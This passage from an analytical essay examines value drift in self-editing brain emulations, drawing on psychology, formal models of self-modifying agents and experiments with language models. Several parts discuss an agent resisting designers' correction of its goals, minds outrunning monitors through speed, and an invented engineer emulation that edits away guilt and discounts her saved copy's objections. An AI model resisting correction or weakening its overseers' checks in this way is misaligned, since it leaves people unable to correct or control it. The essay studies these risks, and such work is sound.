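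An edit can also change an emulation's judgment directly, without the emulation first doing anything. Dissonance and self-perception both begin with something a person has done, and the advisers in the jar experiment had to keep lying before their emotional response faded. An emulation could turn down its guilt about lying without ever telling a lie. It would then miss the moments when people tend to stop. Many of Milgram's participants refused to continue when the learner demanded to be let out, but lowering a number in a file from 0.80 to 0.79 provokes no such protest.

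Copying has the opposite effect, because it can make mistakes reversible. Hanson expects emulations to be able to cheaply read the state of one brain and write it into another, which would allow backups. An emulation could therefore test an edit on a copy, watch the copy for a while and discard the edit if the result was bad. Restoring a backup could undo even a complete change of values, but only if whoever controls the backup still wants to use it. However, Hanson worries that pirates could steal a copy and put millions of duplicates to work as slaves, and the pirates could presumably edit the duplicates too.

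Speed makes an emulated mind harder for others to monitor. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes under nine hours. A mind that made one small edit each subjective day would make 365 in roughly one working day, and a supervisor who checked weekly would find it 19 years older each time. Hanson doubts the first emulations would run this fast, because most of their colleagues and machines would still work at human speed. He also suggests that an emulation might go mad or stop being able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. Long experience could therefore change a mind drastically even if it never edited itself, and at 1,000 times human speed, 300 years would pass in less than four months.

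Finally, an edit to one faculty may alter preferences that nobody meant to change. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Uploading requires a good model of small parts, such as synapses, but not of how those parts produce a memory or a loyalty. An emulation could therefore be able to change any synapse while knowing very little about what most of them do. Side effects would be limited if the brain is what the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts, but it is unclear how well this describes the circuits behind memory, mood and preference. In the simulated fly, training on one odour weakened the response to another until the researchers adjusted the wiring.

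### Changing the standard of judgement

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates the rules that guide a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria that decide which changes to keep. For a person learning the piano, the way he fingers a passage is a rule, practice is a mechanism, and his idea of good playing is a criterion. Koch then distinguishes four cases by how deep a change goes:

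1. The system acts without changing anything about how it works.
2. It changes a low-level rule, such as the fingering.
3. It changes a higher rule or a mechanism, such as how it practises.
4. It changes a criterion, such as what it counts as good playing.

The last case creates what Koch calls the evaluative lock. Suppose a mind replaces its old criterion with a new one. If the old criterion approved the replacement, the change is justified only by a standard the mind no longer holds. If some other criterion approved it, someone has to say what that criterion is and why it should decide. Any guarantee about the change therefore holds only relative to a standard that stayed fixed while the mind judged the change.

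The lock does not make drift inevitable, because the mind can still use its old criterion to reject a change. But if it accepts a slightly different successor, that successor will judge the next proposal, as the Gandhi at 95 judges the sixth pill.

Koch also points out that a change can be deep without being deliberate. If an edit meant to sharpen an emulation's memory also weakened its attachment to an old friend, its criteria would have changed without the emulation having used any of them to approve that change. The altered mind might not consider this damage. Changes to the mechanisms that revise other rules carry a similar risk, since they can impair the mind's ability to detect later mistakes.

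People can usually describe their goals and strategies much better than the brain processes behind them. Engineers can often inspect and change the low-level workings of today's AI systems, but the systems themselves may have no such access. An emulation that can edit itself might combine a person's limited self-knowledge with an engineer's power to make changes. This is an inference from Koch's comparison, and Koch is cautious about the fourth case in general. No one has clearly established that any human or machine has deliberately revised one of its own ultimate criteria.

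### When would an agent leave its goals alone?

A mathematical result gives some reason for optimism. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own goals. It could replace "win at chess" with a goal that gives every situation the maximum score. Whether it does depends on how it values the future.

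An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then will make the change, since its future self will be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic, and the man who edits his mood is rather like it. An ignorant agent overlooks the effect of an edit on its own later choices, so it is indifferent to editing and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees that effect and judges the result by its present goals. It values an action a, which may include an edit, as follows:

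Q(a) = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)]

Here h is the history of events up to and including the result of the action, and u scores that history by the agent's present goals. After the edit, a new policy, π′, determines the agent's later actions. V is the value of everything that follows under that policy, still scored by u. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the chess agent made itself content with every position, it would play worse chess. This would lower V, so the agent does not change its goals.

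Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original goals in the situations that actually arise. It may still edit itself, for example to compute faster, but the edits will be harmless. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The agent has a single set of goals, which give each moment a score between 0 and 1, and it discounts the future at a constant rate.
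- It always chooses the best action available.
- It knows how each edit would change its later behaviour.
- Neither its goals nor the world's response depends on an edit as such, only on what the agent then does.
- Nobody else edits it.

The fourth assumption rules out the Gandhi story, because nobody in this model can pay an agent to take a pill. If someone could, even a realistic agent might accept a slightly worse successor for enough money to serve its present goals. An employer who hires only edited copies would break the assumption in the same way.

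Keeping one's goals isn't always good, either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. If its goals were supposed to improve as it learned, it would want to make itself stop learning. Charlie, who refuses a cure for his depression, has a similar problem.

### What small errors do

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly. Their agent may fall short of the best attainable value by a small amount, ε, as judged at the start. They asked how badly it could be doing later, if someone measured its prospects afresh after t − 1 steps. The largest possible loss is the smaller of two numbers:

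ε/γ^(t − 1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The first number grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of size L that begins after t − 1 steps counts as only γ^(t − 1) × L at the start, so the agent can accept a disastrous edit while staying within its small margin of error, provided the disaster is far enough away. The second number is the most value an agent can ever have, so it can't lose more than that. With γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, and an initial error of 0.1 could grow like this:

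| Steps since the start | Largest possible loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 2% |
| 500 | 15% |
| about 690 | 100% |

An agent that cares less about the future is at greater risk. With γ = 0.9, the same initial share of 0.1% could become a total loss in about 66 steps.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline this way. They also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too short a time horizon. These errors also cause losses, but the possible loss doesn't grow as the agent modifies itself, because it still makes the best choices by its nearly correct standards. Knowing about its own weakness might not help an agent that chooses imperfectly, since its reasoning about the weakness would be prone to the same errors.

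A human-like mind may not fit either model. Koch thinks that people probably have several criteria, which depend on context and sometimes conflict, rather than one fixed set of goals. People also make some very large errors, so there may be no small ε that bounds them. And in both papers the agent selects its next policy directly, whereas an emulation would select a change to some synapses and discover afterwards what policy resulted. The proof that realistic agents keep their goals therefore gives little reason to expect that an emulation would keep its own. The worst-case formula does not predict that an emulation would decline, but it shows that an agent can start out almost perfectly rational and still ruin itself through its own edits.

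### Could an emulation improve without drifting?

Some writers on AI safety argue that nobody could make emulations much more intelligent without changing what they value, at least until researchers understand what human preferences are. They reason that preserving values requires knowing what those values consist of. Rules of thumb about human values might work for familiar minds but fail for unfamiliar ones. Emulations would then have to stay close to ordinary humans or accept drift. The drift would not correct itself, because a mind with slightly different values has no reason to return to the old ones. It would stop only when some later version learned to keep its values fixed, and by then those values would no longer be the original person's.

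The argument about correction is sound for a mind on its own. But drift is not inevitable, because other people, institutions and saved copies could help return a mind to its earlier values even when it had no wish to go back. Nobody has estimated how much preferences would change with a given gain in intelligence. Some edits might also bring a person's everyday wishes closer to what he would want after long reflection, and he might reasonably welcome those.

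A more relaxed view is that gradual change is just changing one's mind. Modern people care less about honour than the ancient Greeks did, and few regard this as a catastrophe. But they judge the change by modern values, and any mind tends to approve of the values it has. If emulations came to care only about copying themselves, they might look back just as calmly. Still, Charlie's case shows that the earlier self's objection does not settle whether the change was bad.

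Asking how the change came about seems more useful than either verdict. A person who gives up a belief after hearing an argument has judged it by standards he already held, and the same argument might have persuaded his earlier self. An edit can produce the new belief without giving the mind a reason for it, either before or after the edit. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because people also change through habit, ageing and the company they keep. But before making an edit, a mind could at least ask whether it could have reached the same view by thinking.

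In 2025 a further argument for emulation appeared in the debate about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. It holds that a faithful copy of a decent person would probably care about the original and about the same people and projects, even if it ran much faster. Nobody has found an equally convincing way to give human values to a machine built from scratch. Supporters of the argument accept that a copy would tend to drift away from the original unless it kept studying the original's goals, and that running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane.

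Critics of the 2025 proposal make several objections:

- Some people have terrible values, and a perfect copy of one of them would be dangerous from the start.
- Emulation could create greater differences in power than have ever existed, and people have often abused such differences.
- A company that used only human-like minds might lose to one willing to build stranger and more capable ones, for example with room in working memory for a million items instead of about seven.
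- People's values change within ten years at normal speed, so a fast copy could soon differ from its original.

Supporters reply that society could emulate many people, choose the first ones carefully and outlaw reckless modifications. These measures might deal with a few bad individuals, but they do less to address competition, because the companies with the most to gain from a forbidden edit would also have the strongest reason to hide it.

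The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed enhancing emulations gradually, with less altered copies reviewing each step. Whether this prevents drift depends on which copy reviews the changes. Small changes can still add up if each version reviews only the next. The original can prevent this if it is able to veto any version that differs too much from itself, which gives it the same role as Gandhi's friend.

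Reviewers could also drift, since an original that ran continuously for years would accumulate experience and might grow used to its altered successors. An emulation project could avoid this by starting a fresh copy from storage for every review, but each copy would have to learn the whole history, and it might not understand a much more intelligent successor well enough to judge it. A short test could also miss an effect that takes years to appear. At 1,000 times human speed, the test copy could live through a decade in under four days, but the reviewer would then have a decade of behaviour to examine. The review is useful only if the altered mind can't overrule it.

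### AI agents that rewrote their own values

The closest thing to an experiment on self-revised values used AI agents that write computer programs. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave each agent a short statement of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement, on openness, favoured bold changes, while another, on conservation, favoured methods that had already worked. The researchers normally restored the original statement before every session. In a follow-up on one programming contest problem, they let the agents rewrite their statements and carry the new versions forward. They did ten runs for each starting statement.

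| Starting statement | Average final score, statement fixed | Average final score, agent could revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to about a third of its size. Agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to be several times their original length. This might look like different minds drifting towards the same values under pressure from the same job.

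The evidence for that is weak. The scores measure how well the programs worked, so they can converge even if the statements don't. Only two of the six changes were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for six comparisons. The longer statements may also just be notes about the task, which an agent with no memory between sessions had good reason to write.

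More importantly, the agents could edit a text file but not themselves. In every session, the same language model, Claude Opus 5, read the statement and decided how to revise it, and the safety rules stayed fixed. So whatever in the model judged the revisions did not change, whereas an emulation could alter the part of itself that judges its changes. Liang and colleagues also did not test whether the revised statements affected the agents' work on other tasks, which would have been a first check on whether anything like a general value had changed.

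## Which of the human mechanisms would carry over to such a mind?

By definition, a faithful emulation would start with the original person's psychological tendencies, because it would reproduce the brain processes that cause them. But it might not go on to change in the same way. Some of the mechanisms behind gradual change in people also depend on the presence of other people or on a lack of records, and an emulation that edits itself could alter the mechanisms that depend on its brain. Any claim about how it would behave is an inference from evidence about people.

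### Mechanisms inside the brain

There is moderate evidence that people act consistently with what they have done before, at least when one helpful act follows another, though few experiments go beyond a second request. This tendency may need little more than a memory of one's past acts. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, the tendency of people to behave in keeping with their avatars, suggests that self-perception applies best when people's feelings are vague. An emulation might well have vague feelings about a change to its own synapses, since it would have no earlier experience of one. After approving ten edits, it could conclude that it is the kind of mind that improves itself, and approve the eleventh more readily. Payment might weaken this effect, as it seems to in people.

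The human evidence for self-justification is weaker. The largest dissonance experiment found no effect of choice, and people responsible for a failing investment put more into it in some experiments but not in others. If discomfort drives self-justification, an emulation could weaken self-justification by turning down its discomfort. But that discomfort might also have kept it from acting badly. The emulation would also have less need for excuses, because it could edit out an objection instead of arguing with it.

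The sunk cost effect has better support, although many of the experiments use hypothetical decisions. A faithful copy would presumably dislike waste as much as the original did. Backups would make many edits reversible, but an emulation might come to regret an edit only after living with it for two subjective years. Restoring the backup would then erase the skills and friendships it had gained in that time. Even a mind that ignored sunk costs might keep the edit to avoid those losses.

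Emotional adaptation depends on emotional circuits and repeated acts. The evidence that it makes lying easier comes mainly from one experiment with 25 brain scans. Directly editing guilt would largely replace this mechanism, although ordinary adaptation could also continue if the copy learned from experience as a brain does.

People's standards also shift with the examples they have recently seen. The evidence for this is fairly good for judgements of coloured dots but thin for ethical judgements, where the standard became stricter, not laxer. An emulation that edited itself every day would have many recent edits to compare each new one with. Feedback might keep the emulation's standard steady.

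The evidence that people remember their former views poorly is fairly strong. An emulation could correct this more easily than any of the other mechanisms, by checking stored answers or a saved copy of itself. But an emulation with access to its own files could also alter those records.

### Mechanisms that depend on other people

The evidence that weak outside ties make conversion easier is suggestive but comes mostly from small comparisons. An emulation could lose its ties through speed alone. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a friend who took a day to answer a message would seem to take nearly three years. The emulation could slow down to talk, but it would fall behind colleagues who didn't. If it edited away its loneliness, it would lose much of its reason to slow down. A reader commenting on *Value drift threat models*, an essay about AI systems that redesign themselves, argues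 that a rapid and permanent change of surroundings can cause drift even if nobody modifies the mind.

Group pressure strongly affects what people do, and discussion moves like-minded people further in the direction they already lean. It is less clear how long their opinions stay changed. An emulation's group might consist of its own copies, which would share its temperament, most of its memories and perhaps its edits, so their agreement would be poor evidence that an edit was safe. An emulation could reduce its wish to fit in, but an employer might prefer to hire copies that had increased it.

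Much of what looks like gradual change in cults and among viewers of extreme videos may be explained by sorting, in which people who were already willing join and stay. Sorting changes who is in a group, so it can't change a single mind. It would work faster among emulations than among humans, because employers could copy the willing ones.

| Mechanism | Human evidence | What it seems to depend on (partly inferred) | Would a faithful copy have it? (inferred) | Effect of control over its own edits (inferred) |
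|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past acts | Moderate for two helpful acts, very little for a long series | Memory of one's own acts, and often a request | Yes | Probably stronger, since each edit is a further act |
| Self-justification | Weak or mixed | Discomfort and a feeling of responsibility | Yes, as far as the original had it | Weaker if it reduces discomfort |
| Sunk cost | Fairly strong, often in imagined decisions | Dislike of waste and loss | Yes | Weaker for edits it can undo cheaply |
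| Emotional adaptation | Limited | Emotional circuits and repeated acts | Yes, if it learns as a brain does | Largely replaced by direct edits |
| Shifting standards | Fairly good for colours, thin for ethics | Recent examples and lack of feedback | Yes | Stronger with frequent edits, weaker with fixed test cases |
| Poor memory of former views | Fairly strong | Reconstructed memories and missing records | Yes, if it keeps no records | Much weaker with secure records |
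| Loss of outside ties | Suggestive | Social setting | Depends on its speed and company | Stronger if it edits away loneliness |
| Group pressure | Strong for conduct, weaker for lasting values | Other people and a wish to fit in | Yes, in a group | Depends on who chooses the edits |
| Sorting of the willing | Often explains the data as well as personal change does | Differences between people | Affects populations, not one copy | Stronger, because others can copy the willing |

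### Do these mechanisms need a biological brain?

If a mechanism can operate without a body or emotions, editing an emulation's emotions might not remove it. Researchers can check for such mechanisms, to a limited extent, in language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing to continue text. They have run the classic experiments on several of these models.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested escalation of commitment in OpenAI's o4-mini with 6,500 trials across four studies. They call their work the first of its kind, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) had already described a test comparing a model's commitment to its own past decision with its commitment to someone else's.

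The first study used Staw's investment case. When the division that received the original $10 million had failed, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million if it had made the first decision itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw's students did the opposite. But the researchers told only the responsible version that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more cautious.

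In the second study, the model advised a vice-president. It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division, but it supported moving the money elsewhere in only 13% of trials. When the division had recovered, the model supported moving money away from it in 86% of trials. That would be odd advice, so the scoring may not measure what it appears to.

Escalation was common in the other two studies. In the third, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 99% of trials when the copies were equals and in 46% when one copy decided and the other only advised. However, the published figures are inconsistent, so they do not confirm that an emulation should avoid relying on its own copies for advice. The average share of money given to one division is listed as 46% in one condition, 99% in the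 other and 49% overall, but two groups of almost equal size should average about 73%.

In the fourth study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The researchers did not run the same case without these pressures, so we can't tell how much difference the pressures made. The executive also held stock options tied to the division, which gave him a selfish reason to support it.

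Later experiments did more to separate the effect of past effort from that of responsibility. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question to answer by searching a small set of documents about invented people and events. Before a model began, the researchers filled its record with ten fruitless searches. Eight of the nine models tested were then less likely to switch to a productive line of search than they were after ten neutral searches of similar length. The drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points for seven of them and 64 points for the other, Qwen3-Next. Describing the fruitless searches as another assistant's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference. Failed work can therefore keep a model on an unproductive course without anything like self-justification.

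In other tests, models behaved little like people. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, compared with about 35 percentage points in people. The scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects, so the sensible answer was easy to see. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that most models differed from people in how long they stuck with a goal they should have abandoned.

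The main evidence on dissonance comes from GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject, and then rate Putin as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion. In the larger of their two preregistered studies (900 conversations), they either demanded a particular essay or told the model it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful to them.

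| Essay | Shift in rating when the essay was demanded | Shift when the model was told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 2.0 standard deviations upwards | 2.7 standard deviations upwards |
| Against Putin | 1.4 standard deviations downwards | 1.8 standard deviations downwards |

These shifts can't be compared directly with the 0.26 standard deviations that separated essay-writers from others in the human tuition-fee experiment, even though they are far larger. A standard deviation among people reflects real differences of opinion, whereas repeated runs of one model vary much less. The effect of choice is more interesting because the largest human experiment didn't find one. A model that had learned how psychologists describe dissonance might reproduce the textbook result whether or not people behave that way.

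Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offered a simpler explanation. They repeated the first Putin study but sometimes supplied the essay themselves, and the ratings still shifted towards it, so favourable or hostile text in the conversation was evidently enough. They did not repeat the comparison between free choice and a demand, whose result is harder to explain this way, though they point out that trivial differences in wording can change a model's output a great deal. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidated the criticism.

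In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used a different model, the language model Gemma 2, to simulate participants in three classic experiments, including the one in which students praised a boring task. Without further guidance, the simulated participants' attitudes did not change in any of the experiments. They changed as expected when the researchers made the model follow a theory's steps, such as looking for a conflict between attitudes and behaviour and then choosing a way to resolve it. The researchers also adjusted the scenes by hand until the results were stable. A machine without feelings can therefore reproduce dissonance, but in this case people had written the mechanism into it.

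Some later work uses "cognitive dissonance" more loosely. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), for example, applies the term to models shown evidence against their health beliefs, so it tests how easily others persuade them rather than how their own actions affect them.

Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment supports the objection that models merely imitate human text. In the original, a person hears several others give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines, and goes along with them about 37% of the time. gpt-oss-120B never did so when the task was described as routine. When the instructions named the Asch experiment, it conformed in 83% of trials, stating the correct answer and then overriding it. With strings of symbols in place of lines, the figure was 39%. Two other models hardly conformed under either description. gpt-oss-120B may have been acting out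 an experiment described in its training data, though the name could also have served as an instruction to conform.

Language models give way to simulated peers on matters of opinion. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave way when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it, and GPT-4o-mini when 40% to 50% did. Differences this large make it hard to treat any one model as a stand-in for people.

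Language models are therefore weak evidence about emulations in either direction. A model that behaves like people may have learned the behaviour from their writing, and an emulation might behave like people even if language models don't, because it would copy the brain itself. Animals offer a better test, since they can't have learned the behaviour from human writing. Lehr and colleagues cite research that found similar consistency effects in monkeys and rats, such as rats valuing a reward more after working hard for it. This suggests that part of the mechanism lies in brain circuits that people share with other animals, which a faithful copy would also have.

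### An engineer makes six edits

An invented case shows how the mechanisms could combine. Ruth is an emulated engineer who checks bridge designs and is allowed to edit herself. Before her first edit, she judges 40 old designs, rejects 20 of them, and stores her verdicts with a copy of herself. After each edit, she judges the designs again without looking at the old verdicts.

Ruth compares each edit with the step before it, and keeps the edit if the number of designs she rejects has fallen by no more than three. Her original self also set an alarm that compares her with the start, when she rejected 20. If she ever rejects fewer than 15, she must consult the saved copy.

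| Edit | Designs rejected | Change since the last edit | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Less fatigue | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Less boredom | 19 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Less distress at criticism | 17 | −2 | −3 |
| 4. Less worry about unlikely failures | 14 | −3 | −6, alarm |
| 5. Less guilt about approving doubtful designs | 11 | −3 | −9, alarm |
| 6. Less weight on the saved copy's objections | 11 | 0 | −9, alarm |

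The first edit does what Ruth wanted. She can work into the evening without making mistakes, and her original self would have no complaint. She also sees her friends less often.

By the second edit, Ruth has begun to think of herself as someone who adjusts her mind to suit her work, so this edit is easier to approve because it is consistent with the first. She used to go out to see people when she was bored, but now she rarely leaves her desk. The test on old designs can't detect this loss of outside ties, but a record of how she used to spend her weeks would.

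Ruth makes the third edit after a colleague criticises her work and she broods over it for days. The edit may help, since she now has less need to justify herself. But a sharp comment used to make her recheck her calculations, and now she often lets it pass.

The alarm goes off with the fourth edit. Ruth has got used to the designs she now approves, so a doubtful one no longer stands out. The edit passes her rule because she rejects only three fewer designs than last time. The saved copy objects that she has approved six designs it would have rejected. Ruth listens calmly, because criticism no longer upsets her, and decides that the copy is tired and anxious, as she used to be.

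She could be partly right. Some of her early rejections may have been overcautious, so the alarm doesn't prove that her values have drifted. Other engineers could calculate how risky the six designs are. Ruth might dispute their figures, which would be a disagreement about facts, but if she accepts them and minds the danger to the public less than she used to, her values have changed.

Ruth makes her fifth edit under outside pressure. Her firm gives more work to emulations that approve designs quickly, and makes extra copies of them. She lowers her guilt directly, rather than getting used to it by approving a series of bad designs. Going back would now erase a year of experience, which she counts as another reason to continue.

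By the sixth edit, the saved copy has objected twice and Ruth finds its objections tiresome, so she uses this edit to give its opinion less weight. Her verdicts on the old designs stay the same, so comparing them with those from the last step reveals no problem. The copy still objects, but she no longer cares what it thinks. This edit does the most to ensure that she won't turn back. If her firm or a regulator had been able to stop her after the fourth edit, her opinion of the copy would have mattered much less.

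### Could it remove its biases first?

Ruth might have avoided all this by editing out her own biases first. A mind that can edit itself could start by removing its tendencies to misremember its old opinions, give weight to sunk costs and bend to group pressure, which would improve every later decision. The human evidence comes from people who can't do this, so it may exaggerate the danger to a mind that can.

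The argument works best where there is a clear standard of error. The original could check a repaired memory against stored answers and test a correction for the sunk-cost bias with money problems that have known solutions. An emulation that began with these repairs, before editing its emotions, would probably be safer than Ruth.

Other tendencies are harder to classify. The wish to be consistent with past acts can lead someone from a small favour to a large one, but it also helps people keep promises. If Gandhi at 95 no longer cared about consistency, he would have one less reason to respect his fence. A mind that has decided to harm someone can see its own distress as an irrational obstacle. An emulation would also be most likely to notice the biases that caused it trouble. Ruth removed feelings that were unpleasant or slowed her work, whereas a bias towards thinking well of herself would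 have caused her no discomfort.

If the current version of the mind decides what counts as a bias, it can mistake a lost scruple for a corrected error. *Value drift threat models* describes an AI that notices its values changing and regards the change as correct moral reasoning, much as people regard the rejection of slavery. The essay also points out that people leave out some of what they care about when they make big, deliberate choices. Someone writing moral philosophy, for instance, may forget about fun. An emulation that wrote a formal plan to improve itself might keep only the values that were easy to defend in writing.

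Repairs can also have unexpected effects. Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading answer. This raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 percentage points, but MiniMax M2.5 read more of the contrary evidence and became about 10 points less accurate. Bose added one sentence describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. The model stopped conforming in the Asch task, but it also reversed its response to another classic experiment, on whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Both studies changed the models' instructions, not the models themselves, so the comparison with brain edits is loose, but it still gives a reason to test each repair on a copy first.

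Even a mind with no biases could drift, because small steps can add up to a large change without dissonance, sunk costs or a bad memory. Removing those biases would take away some of the pressure in one direction, but payment or competition could add more.

The original mind could list what it considers biases before the first edit and give outsiders the power to stop any repair that goes beyond the list. Its own judgement would then govern the repairs, even where that judgement was poor. For example, Charlie feared that a cure for his depression would delude him, so he would have listed hope as a bias.
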